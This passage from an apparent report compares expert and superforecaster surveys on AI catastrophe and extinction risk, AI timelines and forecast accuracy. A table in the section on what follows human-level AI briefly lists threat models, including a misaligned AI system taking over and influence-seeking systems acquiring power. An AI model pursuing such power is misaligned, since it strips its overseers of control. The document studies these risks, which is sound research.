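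These differences may stem from a more general disagreement about how fast the world changes. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that change is usually slow, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of other large mammals after humans reached their continents. Both starting points are reasonable, but they lead to very different estimates even before considering anything specific to AI. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments.

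If the sceptics' general assumption about change matters, superforecasters should give lower estimates than experts on other dangers too. They did on at least one, nuclear war. Nuclear experts in the XPT put the chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. That is close to the eightfold gap on AI, even though nuclear weapons are an old technology and are not expected to improve themselves. Much of the gap on AI may therefore come from disagreements that are not specific to AI.

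Worried people may be more likely to become nuclear experts, which could also explain the nuclear result. Among the XPT's experts, 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The high dropout rate made the remaining experts even less typical. Selection was stronger still in the adversarial collaboration, whose organisers sought people who disagreed. The concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics', but this ratio can't be taken as the usual gap between experts and superforecasters.

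But selection probably doesn't explain the AI experts' 3% by itself. In the AI Impacts survey, where worried people had less reason to sign up, the median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment within a hundred years. That outcome is broader than the XPT's, so the XPT's experts may well have been more worried, but the two groups don't look very different. A commenter on Hadshar's post suggested that the experts had instead anchored on earlier forecasts, because four of the seven forecasts in the tournament's background material were exactly 5%. But the superforecasters had the same material, so anchoring would explain the gap only if they were much better at ignoring it.

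The best explanation seems to be that the two sides expect different things to happen after AI reaches roughly human level and make different assumptions about how quickly the world can change. Running the same kind of collaboration on a subject unrelated to AI would help separate these explanations. If the same sceptics expected slower change there too, their low estimates for AI would look more like a general forecasting habit.

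Different values are another possible cause. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released December 2025) examines interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast for such differences. The researchers used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and label each premise as a definition, fact, forecast, causal claim or value. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, including those of guests who had never met. Most of the disagreement came from forecasts and causal claims.

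That fits the adversarial collaboration, where the main differences were also about how AI would develop. The method isn't ideal for finding values, though, because people often leave them unstated. The models had to supply at least one missing premise in about three quarters of the arguments, and speakers left out values more often than any other type. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers, but podcast guests may also have reasons they don't give in an interview.

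Two guests, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, differed in much the same way as the two groups in the collaboration. They both consider extinction unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as AI improves, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks nobody would get a chance to fix an existential mistake.

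## How likely do experts think each kind of AI catastrophe is?

The forecasters in the XPT and the adversarial collaboration gave probabilities for AI disasters from any cause. Saeri and colleagues asked their Delphi panel of 272 experts about 24 specific risks. Assuming no new safety measures, the average estimated chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. About half a year later, a different panel's answers implied only about a 15% chance of any major AI disaster by roughly the same date, including disasters far smaller than the catastrophes in the Delphi study.

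### Twenty-four risks and five levels of harm

The Delphi panel answered the survey questions in September, October and November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. Members needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Universities were the most common employer, and only nine members worked at frontier AI companies. Of the 272 members, 214 completed all three rounds.

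The 24 risks come from a taxonomy that combines 74 earlier frameworks. It covers discrimination, privacy, misinformation, malicious use, overreliance on AI, economic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves. Some entries are fairly narrow, such as fraud and scams. Others are conditions that would make many disasters more likely, such as "competitive dynamics", a race in which developers release unsafe systems to stay ahead.

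For each risk in their field, panel members divided 100 points among five levels. The scale defined these levels for ten kinds of harm, three of which are in the table.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
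| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

According to MIT FutureTech, the experts had to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. An outcome such as a total surveillance state could therefore count as catastrophic even if it killed no one and cost nothing.

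Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because they raised the catastrophic threshold after testing the survey and finding that some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year.

Each expert answered for two policy scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and take no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the second scenario vague, so experts may have imagined different policies.

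### The Delphi panel's estimates

The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the five risks that the panel judged most severe, plus misalignment.

| Risk | Experts in the area | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
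| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

For misalignment, Saeri and colleagues give the 9% and a fall of 8 points, which implies about 17% under business as usual.

The ESPAI concern ratings can't show whether researchers consider misuse or misalignment more likely to cause a disaster. The Delphi estimates are slightly higher for misuse, with 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 17% for misalignment. But the difference is small compared with the width of the interval for weapons and cyberattacks, and the groups of experts who rated the two risks only partly overlapped. A catastrophe on this scale is also far less severe than extinction, so the order could easily be different for the worst outcomes.

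The highest figure doesn't help much with this question, because "dangerous capabilities" covers systems with skills such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned AI or accidents. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, and the model is good at hacking, pursues a goal its developers never intended, and cuts off the power in several countries. That disaster fits at least three of the categories in the table.

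Overlap also explains how 18 risks could each have a probability of at least 10%. If they were separate, mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, the total would be at least 180%. The separate answers allow a very wide range for the probability of at least one catastrophe. It can't be lower than the probability of the likeliest one, so an expert who gives 21.5% to dangerous capabilities must give at least 21.5% to catastrophe overall. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one would be

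1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

Saeri and colleagues think the outcomes are probably correlated, which would make the overall chance lower than under independence.

In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), the psychologist Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, described the result as at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within five years. That is a fair lower bound, but readers could easily mistake it for an estimate of the total risk, which the panel never gave.

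The experts thought even modest measures would help a good deal. With those measures, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell by about 60%, from 16.6% to 7%, while the estimate for power centralization fell by about 40%, from 18% to 11%. The difference in starting estimates can't explain this contrast. Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with high initial estimates have more room to fall, but power centralization started higher and fell less. One panelist thought power centralization was hard to reverse because the companies building AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

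Environmental harm had one of the highest estimates with mitigations, at 12%. However, only 34 experts rated it, the fewest for any risk, and some may have specialised in it because they considered it serious.

### How much did the Delphi panel agree?

The intervals in the table show how uncertain the panel's average is, so a large panel can have a narrow interval even when its members disagree. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe is. They found more disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralization and the welfare of AI systems than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime.

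The width of an interval does allow a rough estimate of the spread. For weapons and cyberattacks, if all 84 experts in the area answered, the standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean) was about

(27.5 − 15.1) ÷ (2 × 1.96) × √84 ≈ 29 percentage points.

That spread is wide for answers with a mean of 21%, since no answer can be below zero. If three quarters of the experts had said 4% and one quarter had said 72%, the mean and spread would have been about the same. The experts surely gave more than two different answers, but the typical expert probably gave weapons and cyberattacks well under 21%. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could calculate the medians.

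Judging by their comments on misalignment, some panelists disagreed about whether the danger exists at all. In a summary for the panel, the organisers wrote that some experts thought misaligned AI was unlikely to cause a catastrophe but could do so very quickly, while others considered it implausible with current designs. One panelist doubted that AI tools could yet form goals of their own. Another thought any harm would come from human values absorbed in training. These experts might give similarly low probabilities for different reasons, and new evidence of AI systems pursuing unintended goals would affect their estimates differently.

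All 272 experts, whatever their specialty, could also choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years.

| Risk | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of the panel on average. Just over a quarter chose the most popular risk, only about twice that share. This wide spread doesn't necessarily mean that the experts disagree, because experts with similar opinions could choose different sets of three if many risks seemed about equally worrying.

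The list of top concerns also differs from the severity ranking. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks outside experts' own fields may come to mind especially easily, or that experts care about harms the severity scale doesn't measure.

### The LEAP forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about a smaller disaster in the panel's ninth survey, or wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines this harm event as one driven by AI that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel as 339 chosen experts from industry, academia and policy.

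The median expert put the chance of this by the end of 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%. In the XPT, the superforecasters had been far less worried than the experts about AI catastrophe and extinction, but they were slightly more pessimistic about this much smaller disaster. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031.

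Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Fewer expected transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Many forecasters therefore expected an accident, whereas Shah and colleagues considered accidents much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. These views are compatible if accidents are common but usually limited, since the threshold of fifty deaths is low enough for a single plane crash to reach.

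The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, which the XPT defines as the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The table gives the experts' medians. The figures with no assumption about progress come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
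| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The estimate for 2100 is 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Some disagreement about the total risk may therefore be about how fast AI will progress, since two experts who accepted every figure in the table would still give different totals if each were certain of a different scenario.

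It is harder to tell how likely LEAP's forecasters think each scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its post *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error in how it reported those probabilities. The error arose from a question that asked for predictions about other people's judgements.

The estimate of 5% by 2100 lies between the XPT medians of 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. The institute's summary of the wave includes catastrophe medians only for the experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters are still much less worried.

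According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. But they disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents or attacks. Some expected these events to prompt protective laws before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. Forecasters who agreed on most of the steps toward a catastrophe could therefore differ widely on the total risk because they disagreed about the last step.

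Forecasters also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about 67% of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% if it is slow. Forecasters who gave higher shares argued that AI is becoming involved in every way a disaster could happen, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks separate from AI. Two people who expect the same pandemic, planned by people with some help from AI, could therefore disagree about whether to count it as an AI catastrophe.

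The institute has also asked four AI models for forecasts. On 10 September 2026, their median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are between two and three times the experts' medians. The models' estimates also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

LEAP also covered authoritarian government, but only in the world's ten largest economies. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. With no assumption about AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

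These outcomes are much milder than global democratic collapse, and the deadline is ten years later than the Delphi study's. The Delphi experts gave power centralization an average of 18%. If they were mainly thinking of authoritarian lock-in, the two panels would disagree strongly. It's more likely that many of them were thinking of wealth, which the category also covers.

### Engineered epidemics

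*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* covers a much more specific form of misuse. In this 2025 study, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the annual probability, for 2028, that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They then revised their estimates on the assumption that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, had gained certain abilities.

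In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's starting estimate was 0.3% a year, which includes epidemics caused without AI. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists' results were similar.

Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. The institute then worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to test OpenAI's o3 model, and found that it had already matched the virologists by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that their estimate should have been closer to 1.5% than 0.3%. But someone surprised by the result could also decide that the test was easier, and passing it less dangerous, than they had thought. Although the two groups agreed, their forecasts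 were inaccurate, since both had expected this ability much later.

The participants were more hopeful about safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but at only 0.4%, close to the starting estimate, if two protections were also in place. Companies would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and firms that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders. An expert who mainly fears this kind of misuse could be quite optimistic about the risk if governments act.

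Experts and generalists may have agreed here because the question specified the culprit, the outcome and a date only a few years away. They didn't need to imagine how AI far beyond human level would behave, which was one of the main disagreements in the adversarial collaboration. The study was also fairly small, with 22 generalists, so it can't rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

Even at 1.5% a year, the chance of such an epidemic over five years would be only about 7%. The Delphi panel's average for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, but that category also includes hacking and military systems.

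### Why are the Delphi estimates so high?

The studies used very different definitions of disaster.

| Estimate | What counts | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, dangerous capabilities | More than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable social harm | To late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| LEAP, AI harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2031 | About 15% (rough calculation) |
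| Biorisk study, human-caused epidemic | More than 100,000 deaths | During 2028 | 0.3% (median) |
| LEAP, AI catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | By 2030 | 0.3% (median) |

The gap of about seventyfold between the first and last rows isn't a contradiction. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so the death threshold in the last row is 800 times higher than in the first. But the first two rows are hard to reconcile. The 15% for a harm event comes from multiplying two answers by the median LEAP expert, the chance of an event by 2050 and the chance that it comes by 2031 if it happens at all:

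62% × 25% ≈ 15%.

This calculation is rough because the product of two medians can differ from the median of each person's product. The same calculation for superforecasters gives about 17.5%. The Delphi panel's average for dangerous capabilities alone is higher than either figure, and the panel also put 17 other risks at 10% or more.

The thresholds for deaths and money make this more puzzling. A single AI disaster that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also count in LEAP, where 50 deaths are enough. LEAP's probability should therefore be at least as high as the Delphi panel's probability of such a disaster.

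This is partly because the Delphi scale includes harms that LEAP leaves out. False information could reach the scale's top level without causing any deaths, for example if nobody could tell truth from lies. The broader scale probably explains much of the estimate for false information and some of the estimate for power centralization. It explains much less of the 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks, because their worst outcomes would usually involve deaths or large financial losses.

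Another difference is that LEAP asked about an event, whereas the Delphi study asked how likely each level of harm was to occur over five years. Experts could reasonably have added up small losses across the whole period. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panelist who made this point about the "substantial" level, which starts at $1 million. If AI put 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 a year out of work for a year, the damage would exceed that threshold, even if everyone else benefited. By the same reasoning, two million such workers would reach the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe.

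Cybercrime could also reach the $100 billion threshold gradually. LEAP's median expert expects losses reported to the FBI to rise from $25 billion in 2026 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow. Estimating the years in between gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. AI would cause only part of this, but that part could still exceed $100 billion.

LEAP and the Delphi study also set different ratios of deaths to financial damage. For its AI models' forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute treats 100,000 deaths as comparable to $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths equals about $110 million in damage, far less than its financial threshold of $100 billion. The Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths equals $2.2 trillion, 22 times its financial threshold. AI would therefore probably reach LEAP's threshold through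 deaths and the Delphi study's through financial damage.

The choice of average probably matters at least as much as the definitions. LEAP reports medians, but the Delphi figures are means. In the invented group from earlier, where a quarter of the experts said 72% and the rest said 4%, the mean was 21% and the median 4%. If the real answers were even moderately similar, the typical Delphi expert's estimate for any one risk could be well below LEAP's 15%. The 18 risks together might still exceed 15%, depending on how much they overlap.

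The five-level format may have raised the estimates too. An unsure panelist who spread the 100 points evenly across the five levels would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the panel's highest averages. The experts did not all do this, because their averages varied between risks and fell when they assumed mitigations. But people who are unsure may still drift towards an even split, which can't happen when a survey asks directly for the probability of one event.

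Different policy assumptions explain some of the remaining gap. The highest Delphi figures assume no new measures against AI risks, while LEAP's forecasters could factor in the policies they expected. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, the Delphi panel's highest averages fall to 12%, which is below LEAP's 15% but still high for a single risk.

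The panels' results may also differ because of who was on them. Saeri and colleagues recruited AI risk specialists, partly through an open self-nomination form, and acknowledge that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts. Members also rated only risks in their own fields, which may have especially concerned them. LEAP drew on a broader group. It's hard to separate this effect from that of the different questions, but asking LEAP's members to fill in the Delphi scale would be a good way to do so.

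## Do experts agree on when the danger would arrive?

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work, using two versions of the question. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 on one version and by 2116 on the other.

The earlier date is for HLMI, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 1,714 people who forecast it had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The later date, from another 774 people, is for full automation of labour, which is defined the same way but for occupations instead of tasks. Both groups had to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. They also had to judge whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it.

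In all three published rounds, researchers expected full automation to arrive decades later than HLMI. Yet it should arrive no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

| ESPAI round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap | Median for an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 5% |
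| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 5% |

This makes it hard to claim that researchers agree on timing. Someone could quote the HLMI date to show that they expect machines to overtake people by the middle of this century, or the automation date to show that they expect it well into the next. Random subsets of the respondents saw each version, so most of the gap must come from the questions. Their forecast moves by 70 years when the wording changes from tasks to occupations, so they probably don't have a firm date in mind.

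Grace and her co-authors don't know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without disruption. The other group first forecast dates for four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about difficult cases may have led them to give later dates. Grace and her co-authors also suggest that people may think of physical work when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks. The two groups' dates for a 10% chance are much closer together, at 2027 and 2037, so the wording mainly affects how long people think the remaining obstacles could last.

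The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the second put it 17 years away.

The gap also makes the risk estimates harder to interpret. ESPAI's question about extinction within a hundred years covered the period to 2123. A respondent who expects machines to overtake people in 2047 is estimating the risk from about 76 years with such machines, while one who expects this in 2116 is estimating the risk from about seven.

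The HLMI date is an average of individual forecasts, so it doesn't show how much researchers agree. The same average could result if everyone were equally unsure, or if half confidently expected HLMI soon and half much later. Grace and colleagues report a wide range of answers. When they asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

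### Did earlier dates make researchers more worried?

Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. This is weak evidence that researchers' risk estimates don't depend on their timelines, because none of the risk questions asked in both years had a deadline. Someone who moved their date from 2060 to 2047 would have little reason to change their answer, unless they thought people would now have too little time to prepare.

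The extinction question with a hundred-year deadline was new in 2023. Even if Grace and her co-authors had asked it in both years, it might not have shown much, since 2047 and 2060 both fall well within a hundred years.

A better test would check whether individuals who expected HLMI earlier also gave higher risks. Anyone could do this with the anonymised answers, because most of the 1,714 people who forecast HLMI also estimated how good or bad its effects would be. One hint of such a link in the published results is that respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher extinction estimates and also expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. But they may differ from other researchers in many ways unrelated to timelines.

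A second hint comes from a survey by the AI Digest, which asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. According to the research group Epoch AI, half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. Only 38% of ESPAI respondents gave this outcome at least a 10% chance. However, the AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, which probably attracted people who were already worried about fast progress.

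LEAP members do connect speed with risk when a question specifies the speed. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. This is better evidence than the comparison between ESPAI rounds because the panel considered both speeds.

### What happens after HLMI?

A date for HLMI leaves open how quickly AI would improve afterwards. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do nearly all research and development, which speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. Grace and colleagues asked about the chance that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even chance" (41 to 60%).

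They also asked other respondents about the years after HLMI. The table gives the medians, from about 280 to 300 people per question.

| Outcome | Two years after HLMI | Thirty years after HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress is dramatically faster, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The typical respondent therefore thinks an explosion within two years is unlikely but far from impossible, and that a great acceleration within a few decades is probable. The 20% is consistent with the "about even chance", because someone can accept the argument and expect the speed-up in the fourth year. Four of these five medians haven't changed since 2016, and the other rose from 50% to 60%. But stable medians don't show that researchers agree, because a group that is evenly divided in every round will also have a stable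 median.

The speed of the transition matters much more for some threat models than for others.

| Threat model | Does it need a fast transition? |
|---|---|
| One misaligned system takes over | Usually, because it has to get far ahead before rivals and defenders can respond |
| Many influence-seeking systems fail together | No, they could spend decades acquiring power before they fail |
| Gradual disempowerment | No, but people have to adopt AI throughout the economy and government |
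| Engineered pandemic | No, AI only has to help with certain biological work, possibly long before HLMI |
| Permanent dictatorship | No, though a sudden lead in AI would make it easier for one group to seize power |
| War between great powers | No, though a country that feared falling behind might attack sooner |

Experts who agree on the HLMI date could still disagree by decades about when the danger arrives. Someone who fears engineered viruses may expect it before HLMI, while someone who fears gradual disempowerment may expect it long afterwards. ESPAI asked when machines could do the work, but gradual disempowerment depends on people letting them do it. The AI Digest's questions reflect a faster scenario, in which automated AI research rapidly increases AI abilities and people hand over power to AI systems.

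The medians also show how experts with the same total risk could differ about how survivable each transition is. Suppose two researchers both put the risk after HLMI at 5%, and both accept the figures in the bottom row of the table about what follows HLMI. One thinks a catastrophe can happen only if machines become vastly better than humans within two years. The other thinks it can happen if they do so at any time within thirty years. Their chances of catastrophe, given the transition each one fears, are

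5% ÷ 10% = 50% and 5% ÷ 60% ≈ 8%.

The first researcher thinks a fast transition would have about an even chance of ending in catastrophe, and that a slower one would be safe. The second thinks people would usually cope with a fast transition, but doesn't think slow progress guarantees safety. The first would therefore see far more value in a policy that slowed AI down.

### Newer dates from LEAP

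LEAP's fourth wave (November and December 2025) and eighth wave (April and May 2026) provide more recent forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the fourth in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and the eighth in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The table shows the date by which the median forecaster in each group gave each of three milestones a 50% chance of happening.

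| Milestone | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies with at most five full-time employees are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AGI, assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2050 | 2047 | |

For the last row, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It had to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

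This seems easier to achieve than HLMI, which includes physical work and leaves no tasks out. Yet the LEAP experts' date is later than ESPAI's 2047, even though they answered more than two years later. The gap is larger than it looks, because the median expert gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The overall chance by 2050 is then roughly

80% × 50% = 40%,

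and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. LEAP includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, and a panel might take a few years to agree that AGI had arrived. These could explain some of the difference, but it's another sign that a date from one survey can't stand for what experts in general believe.

The median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, under the same assumption. This 26-year range describes how unsure the typical expert is, not the spread of predictions across experts, who could disagree by much more or much less. They did disagree a lot on another LEAP question. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize). Another quarter gave 30% or less.

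Superforecasters used to expect slower AI progress than experts, but the difference has shrunk and on some questions reversed. In the fourth wave, experts still tended to predict more progress when the groups disagreed. By the eighth, superforecasters predicted slightly earlier dates than experts for both AGI and the eight-hour software tasks. They had also moved closer to the experts on how important AI will be by 2040. LEAP measures this on a scale where a "technology of the decade" scores 7 and a "technology of the century" scores 8. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, so the gap roughly halved.

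If superforecasters still consider an AI catastrophe much less likely than experts do, slower timelines no longer explain the gap well. That fits the adversarial collaboration, where participants disagreed mainly about what powerful AI would do.

Similar forecasts can also rest on different reasons. In the fourth wave, some forecasters attributed the high value of AI companies and the construction of data centres to a bubble. Others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring more people. Two people with these views could predict the same amount of construction by 2030 but expect very different things to follow.

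### What did LEAP's "rapid progress" question measure?

The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, but the experts hadn't given those probabilities.

In LEAP's first wave, panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The 23% is the average prediction for the rapid scenario.

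The two kinds of answer can be very different. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to exaggerate and call it rapid, should answer 25%. Another forecaster might see a 25% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. If this person gives the average of the possible vote shares, the answer is also 25%. The answers match even though the first forecaster thinks rapid progress won't happen and the second gives it a 25% chance.

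The institute asked about a future vote because a vote gives a definite result, which makes it possible to reward accurate predictions even though "rapid progress" has no exact definition. One of the report's authors argued that predictions of the panel's choice can be used as estimates of the probability that a scenario best matches reality. That may be roughly right if most forecasters expect a clear result. But many may expect a divided panel, since people already disagree about what AI can do now. Some members apparently thought the slow scenario had been achieved by 2025, while one critic considered that scenario close to AGI.

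An expert's overall risk estimate should be an average of their estimates for slow, moderate and rapid progress, weighted by how likely they think each one is. LEAP's 23% can't serve as the weight for rapid progress. The AGI question in the eighth wave also depends on the panel's future opinion, but avoids this problem because respondents gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree.

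### Checking the forecasts against events

The XPT provides the longest record of forecasts that we can check. Of its 172 questions, counting parts separately, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to what happened. Three of the four AI questions were about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

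| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

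Part of the reason may be that experts expected faster change on other subjects too. They forecast that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did. A general expectation of rapid change would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended current trends.

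Newer forecasts have had mixed results. In LEAP's fourth wave, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years early. One reader noted that this meant solving five of fifteen problems, when earlier models had already solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

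The AI Digest's forecasters did better on tests of AI ability. They predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a year of results couldn't show which timeline was better.

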